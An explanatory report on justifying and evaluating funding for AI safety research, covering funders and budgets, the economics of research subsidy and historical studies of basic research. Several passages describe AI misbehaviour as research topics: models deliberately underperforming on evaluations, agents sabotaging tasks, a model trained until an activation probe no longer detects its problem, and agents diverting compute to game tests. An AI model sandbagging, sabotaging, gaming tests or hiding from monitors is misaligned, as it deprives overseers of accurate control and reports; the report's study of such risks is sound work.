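# Justifying and evaluating funding for AI safety research with uncertain applications

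## What is funded, by whom, and what cannot be foreseen

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems. Charities, governments and the companies that build these systems fund it, although nobody can predict at the time of a grant which results will be used, when, or by whom. This uncertainty is greatest in alignment research and interpretability.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are too capable for people to check easily. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, funds such work. Its *Our priority research areas* splits the problem into designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions and stopping the actions of systems that do. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) gives the example of LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer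 scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to act as little as possible like an agent with its own aims, which should lower the risk of deception.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It is needed because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside the network.

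*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues. The researchers trained a small network to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, and give the remainder after division by a fixed prime *p*, much as a clock face wraps round after twelve. They found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle, 2π*ka*/*p* for *a*, using a handful of different whole numbers *k*. It combined the angles with the trigonometric identity cos(*x*+*y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and favoured the answer *c* that maximised cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/*p*), which is largest exactly when *c* is the right remainder. Although this sum doesn't require a neural network, the result is interesting because the network found an exact method its makers never chose, and people could recover it.

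### Basic research with a problem in view

The remainder study does not fit neatly into either basic research, which seeks to understand something without a specific application in view, or applied research, which aims at a practical result. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued that it is a mistake to place research on a single scale between the two. He asked separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use guide the choice of problem. Louis Pasteur's work did both, since he founded much of microbiology while trying to stop spoilage and disease. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research.

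| | Use does not guide the choice of problem | Use guides the choice of problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur): mechanistic interpretability, most alignment theory |
| **Does not seek it** | Careful cataloguing, such as a field guide to birds | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison): dangerous-capability evaluations, most monitoring tools |

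Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do a particular harmful thing if it tried. They belong in the Edison category because a developer or regulator wants the answer for a decision and can use it without knowing why the model behaves as it does. For example, *Request for Proposals* (2025), from the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited tests of whether a model can deliberately underperform in an evaluation, regardless of whether it does so.

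Monitoring tools check a model while it runs and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. Open Philanthropy noted that some methods that use a network's internal signals are feasible without understanding the mechanisms the network has learned.

Mechanistic interpretability is the clearest case of use-inspired basic research in the field. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it.

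Alignment theory is harder to place in Stokes's scheme, which sorts research by motive, because the funder and the researcher may have different motives. The field uses mathematical and conceptual work to study why trained systems turn out as they do and what rules or incentives would keep them under control. One project funded by UK AISI, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, applies the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. Among other things, it studies what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets. An economist might take up that question out of curiosity alone, but the institute funds the work because it wants AI under control. The funder's motive is the relevant one in a report on funding, and it puts most alignment theory in the same category as interpretability.

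### Four uncertainties in one project

A grant might fund a project on detecting sabotage by AI agents. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers stage some episodes in which an agent sabotages its task and others in which it works honestly, and they record the activations *h* from both. They then look for a direction *w* along which the two groups of activations separate. The result is a probe, a small formula that computes *w*·*h* and raises an alarm when the value passes a threshold. The project begins as interpretability research, a search for where the network represents a concept, and if all goes well it ends as a monitoring tool.

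**Does the research succeed?** A probe can separate the staged episodes perfectly and still miss real sabotage. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations rather than the variables that cause the behaviour, so this probe might have learned what staged episodes look like.

Even if the probe works, developers may not adopt it. A developer would have to run it on live systems, and will compare it with simpler options, such as a second model that reads the agent's outputs. In its 2025 funding call, Open Philanthropy described the real-world applications of interpretability as limited so far and said it knew of few cases where interpretability outperformed methods that look only at inputs and outputs.

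The probe has to be ready before the systems that need it are in wide use. A project can also come too early if developers later change how they build models. Barez and colleagues list as an open problem whether the field's methods carry over to models other than transformers, the design behind today's language models.

The use of safety research may do harm as well as good. If a probe finds no problem, a developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding and malicious exploitation of results among the field's risks. A developer might also train a model until the probe no longer detects a problem, and so teach the model to hide it. The same knowledge might also help someone build a more capable model.

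It helps to consider separately whether research will succeed, be used, arrive in time, or do harm, because these uncertainties have different remedies. Better selection of proposals improves the chance of success but does little to increase adoption, which depends on people the grant does not pay. If the research fails, goes unused, or comes too late, the funder loses the money, but if its use does harm, the world is worse off than if the funder had done nothing.

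### Who pays, and how much

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest charitable funder. Its money comes overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field), and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The 2026 grants include $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution.

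The 2026 figure overstates the research that the money will buy in 2026, because a commitment can cover several years. Coefficient's staff, for example, recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, to last for two years. The categories are also wider than alignment and interpretability. For technical AI safety alone, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, the latter across more than 200 grants. The letter, from March, includes a warning that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. That outlook had changed by May, when *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, with staff time as the main limit.

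The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, covers the other charitable funds. Its compiler calls the numbers best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy (advises large donors) | $60M | $350M | The rise in its total over half a year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation (non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Guess from $130M of grants so far and a $1B plan for all causes |
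| Macroscopic (Swiss non-profit) | $30M | $100M | The fund's stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (money from the investor Jaan Tallinn) | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range of $20–40M |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation) | $10M | $20M | Guess; the foundation has published no total |
| Manifund (platform for regranting, in which a chosen expert decides alone how to spend a budget) | $6M | $6M | About $3M in the first half of the year |

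The small funds reach many recipients. Manifund made 234 grants with its $6 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backs individuals and new projects, gives between $5,000 and $200,000 per grant.

All the rows of the bulletin, including Coefficient's, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, where one fund gives through another. The 2025 total includes $400 million for Coefficient instead of $351 million, because the compiler added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds instead of using Coefficient's own categories. The bulletin also has no row for any government or for the companies' own laboratories. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Ord's criteria for what to count differ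 from the bulletin's, so the comparison supports a claim of very large growth but not an exact multiple.

Public money is harder to total. UK AISI's fund for outside researchers, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects after expert review. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), a release from the institute's parent department, promised a second round in summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expected further academic grants. The £27 million is thus a pool for the whole programme, not a yearly budget.

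The coalition behind the £27 million pool includes the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, so adding the pool to the charitable totals counts some money twice. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026), the company said that its money would not influence the choice of projects, and that it wanted research that would matter even if today's dominant methods fail to scale. Britain has a second public programme, Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams it backs in areas such as formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

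AI companies also pay for safety research by their own staff, and this is the largest gap in any total. The available estimates rest on proxies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Olson (2026) used a rough staff count to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compared the investment in their roles to a rounding error beside the spending on capability. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of company publications into safety, capabilities and other. *safety blogs* lists the full sample of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Publications are a poor stand-in for money, since a company may publish its safety work and keep its capability work secret, and a blog post and a paper may differ a hundredfold in cost. Some companies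 also support outsiders in kind. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own model-training service.

Much of the expected growth in funding depends on how well the same companies do. The Next Web reports a projection that wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if both companies go public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since done so. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that established donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so a crash in valuations could reduce the wealth of old and new donors at the same time. One commenter replied that this may be tolerable, because safety funding might be less valuable if AI had stalled.

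### Three judgements about the same money

People who ask whether this spending is worthwhile may have any of three decisions in mind. Justification gives reasons for having a budget at all, and it helps a government or donor decide how much to spend on AI safety instead of, say, malaria vaccines. Prospective evaluation judges research before anyone knows its results, and it helps an official choose among proposals. Retrospective evaluation judges research once its results, or their absence, can be observed. It helps a funder decide whether to renew a grant or close a research line, and whether to trust its own way of choosing what to fund.

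Whether a grant succeeded and whether approving it was a good decision can have different answers. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer training programme run as a side project by students connected with Stanford University. The programme grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which says that more than 80% of its alumni have gone on to full-time work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving recalls that its AI funding felt "highly speculative" in those years. The alumni's later careers are evidence of what the grant achieved, but whether approving it was a good decision depends on what could be known in 2019.

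## Why public and charitable money pays for this research

Richard Nelson made the standard economic case for subsidising research in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), and Kenneth Arrow put it in more general terms in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Both economists concluded that companies left to themselves spend less on research than would be best for society, and that the shortfall is greatest in basic research.

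### Why companies spend too little on research

Arrow treated research as the production of information, which is hard to own. Anyone who buys it can copy it at almost no cost. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Patents give only partial protection. Arrow gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists heat. The discoverer might charge everyone who uses the metal because it resists heat. But a second inventor, prompted by the result to test related metals, would also owe the discoverer something, as would anyone who profits from the second inventor's findings. No patent law could cover all these debts. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay.

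The returns are also uncertain. A company can insure a factory against fire, but insuring a research team against failure would give the team less reason to succeed. Arrow thought large corporations could partly solve this problem because they can run many projects, each small relative to their revenue, and so insure themselves.

Finally, much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for the research, which economists call a knowledge spillover. The problem is greatest for basic research, because its results are used mainly in further research, and a company can profit from them only by preventing others from using them. Nelson added that basic research often proves useful outside the business of the company that paid for it.

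Suppose a study costs 10 and returns 4 to the company that runs it and 30 to everyone else. The company would lose 6, so it declines, even though society would gain 34 for the 10 spent. Any grant above 6 would make the study profitable for the company, but the funder has to guess that figure because the company has a reason to understate what it expects to earn. The table compares this study with two others of the same cost.

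| Return to the company | Return to everyone else | What the company does without a grant | What a full grant of 10 achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | Declines | The study happens, for a net gain of 24 |
| 12 | 22 | Runs the study | Nothing, unless the company puts the 10 it saves to good use |
| 4 | 3 | Declines | The study happens, for a net loss of 3 |

Whether a company will run a worthwhile study depends heavily on how much of the benefit it keeps. Lumen Learning's textbook page *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation* reports that, in a variety of studies, the original inventor received between one-third and one-half of an innovation's total benefit. At one-third, the company in the first row would keep about 11 of the 34 and run the study without help. In general, a company that keeps a share *s* of a total benefit *B* will skip a study of cost *C* if *sB* < *C*, and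 the study is worth doing if *B* > *C*. If *s* is one-third, companies skip worthwhile studies that return between one and three times their cost. If *s* is 4/34, as in the first row, the range extends to 8.5 times the cost. A funder should therefore look for research where companies would keep only a small share of the benefit, since a large total benefit alone doesn't show that they would skip it. The textbook range covers innovations in general, and Arrow's reasoning implies a smaller share for basic research.

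Companies still pay for a great deal of research. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, gives yearly totals of $463 billion for the private sector and $138 billion for the public sector. These figures are compatible with Nelson and Arrow, who predicted too little private research rather than none. But a funder therefore has to ask which research the private sector leaves undone.

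### Which safety research companies will skip

AI companies have commercial reasons to want reliable models, since few customers will pay for a coding agent that deletes their files. The companies also do much of the safety research themselves, so the case for subsidy doesn't apply equally to all of it.

A company that trains its own model to follow instructions keeps most of the benefit, because rivals can't copy the trained model, but if it publishes a method for detecting deception from a model's activations, every rival can use it for free. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name direct subsidies and stronger property rights as a government's two basic tools for such problems. Stronger property rights suit safety research badly, because a patent would let its owner charge other developers for a safety method, or refuse it to them,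 when the public would like all of them to use it. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, admitted that he had once wrongly assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings. By 2006, patent holders had in several cases used their rights to keep competing researchers out.

Risk is a weaker reason for subsidy in this field, because a large AI company can spread its risk across many projects, as Arrow described. Nelson came to think the deeper difficulty was that, in many cases, the people involved had not imagined the path a technology later took, so they could not have put a probability on it. Alignment research for systems that don't exist yet faces much the same difficulty, but public funders can't foresee the path either. Nelson's remedy was to have many people with competing ideas work on a problem. This supports having several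 funders with different views, but does little to justify any particular one.

AI safety research benefits others more than most research does, because a company whose model contributes to a disaster can lose at most what it owns, and the public bears the rest. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent rare and very large harms, even if it could keep every result secret. Grants are only one way to address this. Liability law and regulation can make the company bear more of the loss and, unlike research grants, give it a reason to adopt a safety method.

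These points suggest that companies are least likely to pay for theory about future systems, methods that help all developers equally, tests of one another's models, and research that might show they should delay their own product. They are most likely to pay for training and monitoring that improve what they sell now. Mechanistic interpretability doesn't fit this pattern well, because much of it is basic research, yet AI companies fund it and publish the results. Arrow allowed for motives other than money, and a company may also publish to attract researchers or to look responsible. A funder therefore can't assume that companies neglect research just because it is basic.

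### Two models of the market for safety

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask how far the profit motive takes companies towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a single company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. The supplier decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains over its fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancellation, cost the firms money but not the supplier. A firm's cost per unit of output is

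*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the supplier's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's general data carries over to the firm's task, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, and *b* sets the penalty when the model is less than perfectly trained.

The supplier's training helps every firm, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. If it charges a flat subscription and the firms also do some training, the supplier provides φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount of training that would be best for the industry as a whole, where φ is its bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1. If φ and ρ are both one-half, it provides a quarter of that amount. The firms, by contrast, generally train more than would maximise the industry's profit, because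 they compete with each other.

This model covers safety training with known methods and does not include research. Tsoy also excluded catastrophic risks and considered only everyday errors that more data can reduce. The main welfare measure leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considered AI agents whose aims differ from their owners'. Each firm gives an agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the test. Market prices partly restrain it. If agents everywhere divert a lot of capacity, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Because useful computing is then scarcer and the labour used with it is cheaper, each remaining unit of useful computing earns more, so the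 agent gives up more profit by diverting it.

Pinter then added the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. Its probability is *q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where *X* is total diversion and ξ measures how sensitive the probability is to diversion. The loss cuts profits but does not change the agents' test scores, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive to them and weakens the restraint that prices place on diversion. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy has three possible equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity.

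Each firm in the model ignores what its own agents add to the shared risk. Pinter let firms pay for verification, checks that reduce an agent's incentive to divert. If all firms simply spend more on verification, welfare may not rise, because wages go up and useful work becomes less profitable. But a small coordinated shift of spending from computing capacity to verification can raise welfare. This result is the closest either paper comes to a case for collective spending on alignment.

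To get realistic magnitudes, Pinter asked AI models to suggest the inputs. Their twelve central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. It would be a mistake to treat these as measurements. The same models supplied 36 scenarios, in two of which the chance of a loss was about 68% and 83%.

Both papers support the idea that private spending falls short where safety is shared between firms, but neither can establish how large the shortfall is. Both also leave out the knowledge spillovers that Nelson and Arrow relied on, which would make the shortfall larger.

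### When a grant replaces private money

Economists call it crowding out when public spending displaces private spending. In the table's middle row, the company would have run the study anyway, so a grant of 10 only saves it 10. The funder has in effect paid for whatever the company spends that saving on, which could be another safety study or research to make its models more capable.

In an extreme case of Tsoy's model, each firm has a target *k*ₘ for total safety training and buys only what the supplier hasn't provided, so *k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ). If the target is 100 and the supplier raises its contribution from 40 to 70, each firm cuts its own from 60 to 30 and the total stays at 100. The total rises only when the supplier contributes more than 100. To raise it, the best subsidy therefore goes to the firms while they still do some training, and to the supplier once they have stopped.

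One of the biochemist Terence Kealey's central objections to state funding of science is that it crowds out private funding. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of his work in Issues in Science and Technology, largely accepts that government programmes to develop certain civilian technologies were expensive failures. But it points to agriculture and medicine, where public research supplied basic knowledge and tools that made private applied research far more productive. Public funding of that kind gives companies a reason to spend more on research.

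Outside funding for safety research could crowd out a company's own spending or encourage more of it. An open method for finding concepts inside a network may make the company's safety work cheaper, and so lead it to do more. A free, finished monitoring tool may replace one that the company was about to build. Grants can also displace people. If a grant pays a researcher to do the same work they would have done at a company, the field gains little. These examples don't measure crowding out in AI safety, and a funder has to judge each case by asking what the company would otherwise do.

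### Research that companies pay for but do not control

AI companies contribute to some public funds, including UK AISI's Alignment Project. This fits Arrow's account. If a study costs 10 and would return 4 to each of three companies, none of them will pay for it alone, but their combined return would be 12. Each would still prefer that the other two paid, and a public body can help solve this problem by collecting their contributions.

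Companies willing to pay for this research could in principle do it in their own laboratories. The reason to keep it outside is that companies may not pursue or publish unwelcome results. A company that finds a serious flaw in its model shortly before release has a financial reason to stop looking or to say little. Outside researchers can publish such a flaw and test several companies' models in the same way. In his 1959 paper, Nelson preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they were much more accustomed than business laboratories to making their findings fully public.

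OpenAI's promise not to influence which projects the Alignment Project chooses gives the research some independence. But the promise doesn't give researchers access to OpenAI's most capable models or to the company's records of how it trained them. Outside researchers who depend on a company for such access may hesitate to offend it, even if someone else pays their salaries.

### The reasons governments give

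Research published in Britain is as useful to a company in California as to a British one. A national government that pays for it therefore gets only part of the benefit for its own country, whereas a charity with global aims can count all of it. This may explain why governments tend to justify alignment research by what it will do for their own country.

When Britain's DSIT announced the Alignment Project's new backers in February 2026, it presented alignment research as a way to make AI trustworthy enough for people and businesses to adopt. This is an incomplete case for public money, because companies that sell AI already have a reason to earn their customers' trust. The case is stronger if one company's accident puts people off every company's products. The Alignment Project's funding pool is £27 million, only part of which came from the British government.

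The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a different emphasis. It notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Here the government is a customer that wants a reliable product, so it would have a reason to pay for the research even if nobody else benefited. However, the plan attached no sum to the programme, and a policy document can't appropriate money, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than the British fund.

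Neither justification is primarily about preventing catastrophe. This could affect what gets funded, because research that makes today's products more trustworthy, or more useful to an army, may not be the research that would keep a far more capable system under control.

### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

Even if companies underinvest in alignment research, public and charitable money might do more good elsewhere. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that waiting for a solution to alignment risks delaying measures society already needs, and favors investing now in reducing harm and making institutions more resilient.

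Großmann gives three reasons. First, people disagree about values, and their values change, partly because of AI, so there is no fixed target to align a system with. Second, even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet it. Großmann cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every system of a sufficiently general kind, whether it has a given non-trivial alignment property across all possible inputs. Third, systems that are each aligned can still do harm together. In one study Großmann describes, groups of agents built from models trained to follow ethical principles achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on the ethical criteria.

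One reply Großmann discusses is that society could agree on a fair process for choosing principles instead of on the values themselves. Großmann finds this more plausible but answers that people must then define a fair process. Another reply is Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees. Großmann objects that such guarantees are only as good as the model of the world.

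The most important reply for funders is that alignment need not be perfect to be worth funding. Großmann answers that rare failures add up when people use a system on a vast scale. That is true, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times in a billion. But large-scale use also makes research more valuable, because a tenfold improvement would prevent 900 of those failures. The impossibility proofs don't change this, because they concern general guarantees, and Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. For example, a probe that detects some kinds of sabotage can be useful without a complete theory of human values.

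Großmann also grants that alignment remains an important form of risk control and that much of the research gives useful insight into how models fail. The paper doesn't compare the next million pounds spent on alignment with the next million spent on resilience, so it doesn't show that the opportunity cost is high. It does weaken any case for funding that depends on solving alignment once and for all, and it gives funders good reason to compare the two. Nelson's and Arrow's arguments can't settle that comparison, because work on resilience also benefits people who don't pay for it, and companies will neglect it for the same reasons.

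### How much to spend, and on what

Arrow recognized this gap in the argument. In principle, he wrote, society should put money into research until the last dollar spent does as much good there as it would elsewhere. He thought such calculations were even more tenuous for research than for roads and bridges. Probably the best one could do, he thought, was estimate future returns from past ones and raise or lower spending accordingly.

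The failure of markets also does not show that public funders will choose well. In a comment published with Arrow's chapter, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation described how the American military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps flew them before choosing. Later the Air Force chose from drawings and estimates. Companies tended to promise too much at that stage, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. A funder of alignment research also has to choose from written proposals, usually without a prototype to test.

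The worked example gave the return to everyone else as 30. A real funder doesn't have that number, and without it can't tell a study that returns 30 to others from one that returns 3, because the company declines both.

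## How basic research has led to applications in other sciences

Arrow suggested using the returns to past research to estimate the returns to future research. Researchers have tried to measure those past returns since the 1960s. Some trace successful products back to the research behind them, and others follow discoveries forward to see whether anyone used them. More recent studies count the research papers that patents cite, or compare areas of science that received more or less money by chance. Most of this work concerns medicine. The results differ widely, largely because the studies measure different things.

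### Tracing weapons and inventions backwards

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending was worthwhile. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers studied 20 weapon systems and other equipment, including the Polaris missile, two naval mines and a navigation satellite. According to the final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), each team compared a system with its predecessor, looked for science or technology that the older system had not used, and traced it to its source. The teams documented 710 "events", in each of which someone conceived a new idea and tested whether it was feasible. A component might depend on one event or a long chain of them. A more exhaustive search might have found an estimated two to three times as many events.

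The teams classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning basic research done to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967), a summary by the project's leaders in the journal *Science*, stressed that a weapon usually improved because engineers combined many innovations. Only 10% of those innovations had existed when the older system was designed.

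Many scientists objected. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news report from the time, notes that federal officials saw Hindsight as having no direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, commissioned its own study, TRACES. Its researchers traced the histories of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (a material for early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules so that chemists can study them). They classified about 70% of the events in these histories as non-mission research (a search for knowledge without special regard for its application), about 20% as mission-oriented research and 10% as development.

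These researchers traced the history of ferrites as far back as crystal chemistry in 1895. Their account continues, with gaps of many years, through work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetic theory. It ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers put ferrites to their first commercial use.

The look-back period explains only part of the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES. Hindsight looked back about 20 years, counting only events after 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose there were 100 events, of which 70 were non-mission, 20 mission-oriented and 10 development. A 20-year limit would leave 21 non-mission events and about 12 mission-oriented ones. Even if all 10 development events fell within the limit, non-mission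 research would still account for 21 of the remaining 43, or nearly half, which is far above the 0.3% in Hindsight.

Definitions probably explain much of the rest. A Hindsight event had to include a test of feasibility, so a scientific result that nobody had yet tried to use could hardly qualify. Hindsight also compared each system with an older one and excluded everything the two had in common, including most of physics. TRACES had less detailed rules, and each team classified its own events. The successes they examined also differed, with Hindsight covering improved versions of existing weapons and TRACES covering new inventions.

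Counting events also gives each one the same weight. The transistor, one of the few Hindsight events from basic science, changed almost every later weapon system, but it counts the same as a small improvement to a fuse.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that the study had not examined the role of basic science, and doubted that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. It also noted that engineers learn Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations as students, a benefit of basic science that a count of recent events would not include.

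Some of its other findings are more useful to a funder than the 0.3% figure. Several systems relied on the same scientific advances, including information theory and transistor technology. Most of that work was not tied to a particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. This is close to what Stokes called use-inspired basic research. In a sample of important scientific contributions, the successful researchers had disagreed with their peers about which approach was best, moved elsewhere and found new funders. The office concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding, a conclusion Nelson also reached for different reasons.

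### The same dispute in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps's "Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science" (1976) is the best-known attempt to trace medical advances back to the research behind them. Comroe and Dripps asked specialists to choose the ten most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, then worked with consultants to select 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. They classified about 62% of the articles as basic research, and found that 41% of the 529 reported work that had no clinical aim at the time.

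These two percentages differ because Comroe and Dripps defined basic research broadly, including any study that tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even if the researchers were studying patients and hoped to treat them. They also set no limit on how far back to look. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), a review of time-lag studies, lists a gap of 306 years for the electrocardiogram.

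| | Project Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successes studied** | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine |
| **How far back** | To 1945 | To the 1850s | No fixed limit |
| **What counted** | A new idea and a first test of its feasibility | A step in research or development, as classified by each team | An article that the authors and their consultants considered essential |
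| **Share of basic research** | 0.3% undirected science | About 70% non-mission research | About 62% basic; 41% with no clinical aim |

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in "Basic Research and Health", reassessed this work and concluded that its method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. The main difficulty is that another group of experts might choose different key articles. They instead started with advances in the care of newborn babies and traced the reference lists of papers back through four generations. By their measure, only between 2% and 21% of the underlying research was basic.

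Newer studies also find long research histories behind medical products. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, an article on how to judge the benefits of animal research, describes a study that traced the research behind two recent drugs. Ipilimumab, a cancer drug, depended mainly on 433 publications over 46 years, and ivacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, on 355 publications over 47 years. These numbers make it implausible that drug companies could have done without the earlier research, but they don't measure how much other research from the same decades led to no applications.

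### Why successes alone can't give a success rate

All these studies begin with products that worked. They estimate the probability that a success depended on basic research, whereas a funder needs the probability that basic research will lead to a success. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

P(success | basic) = P(basic | success) × P(success) / P(basic)

Suppose a field funds 1,000 basic projects and 100 applied ones, and six of the basic projects and four of the applied ones each lead to one useful product. A researcher who traces the products back to their origins will find that 60% came from basic research. But only 0.6% of the basic projects led to a product, compared with 4% of the applied ones. The 60% is high mainly because the field funded so many basic projects.

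Studying only successful projects can also make basic research look worse than it is. Undirected science supplied 0.3% of Hindsight's events, but if it had received only 0.1% of the money, it would have been unusually productive for its cost. Measuring how often research succeeds requires including the projects that failed.

### Following promising discoveries forwards

"Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications" (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) identified 101 articles, published in leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly claimed their finding could lead to a new treatment or a new way to prevent disease. It then checked what had become of each by October 2002.

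By then, 27 of the 101 findings had led to at least one published randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. For 19 of them, at least one trial had a favourable result. Regulators had licensed five for clinical use, but doctors used only one extensively for its licensed purpose. A finding with no published human study within ten years of the original article was unlikely to have one later.

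Whether one success in 101 is a poor return depends on the value of the success. If each finding had cost $1 million and the widely used treatment had been worth $1 billion, the group would have been an excellent investment, even though any single finding would probably have failed. The 2003 study did not estimate either figure.

The sample also makes the success rate hard to apply elsewhere. The findings appeared in prominent journals, and their authors already saw a medical use for them, so ordinary basic research would probably do worse on the same test. But the test recorded only the use the authors had in mind, so a laboratory technique that failed as a treatment and later helped hundreds of other researchers would have counted as a failure.

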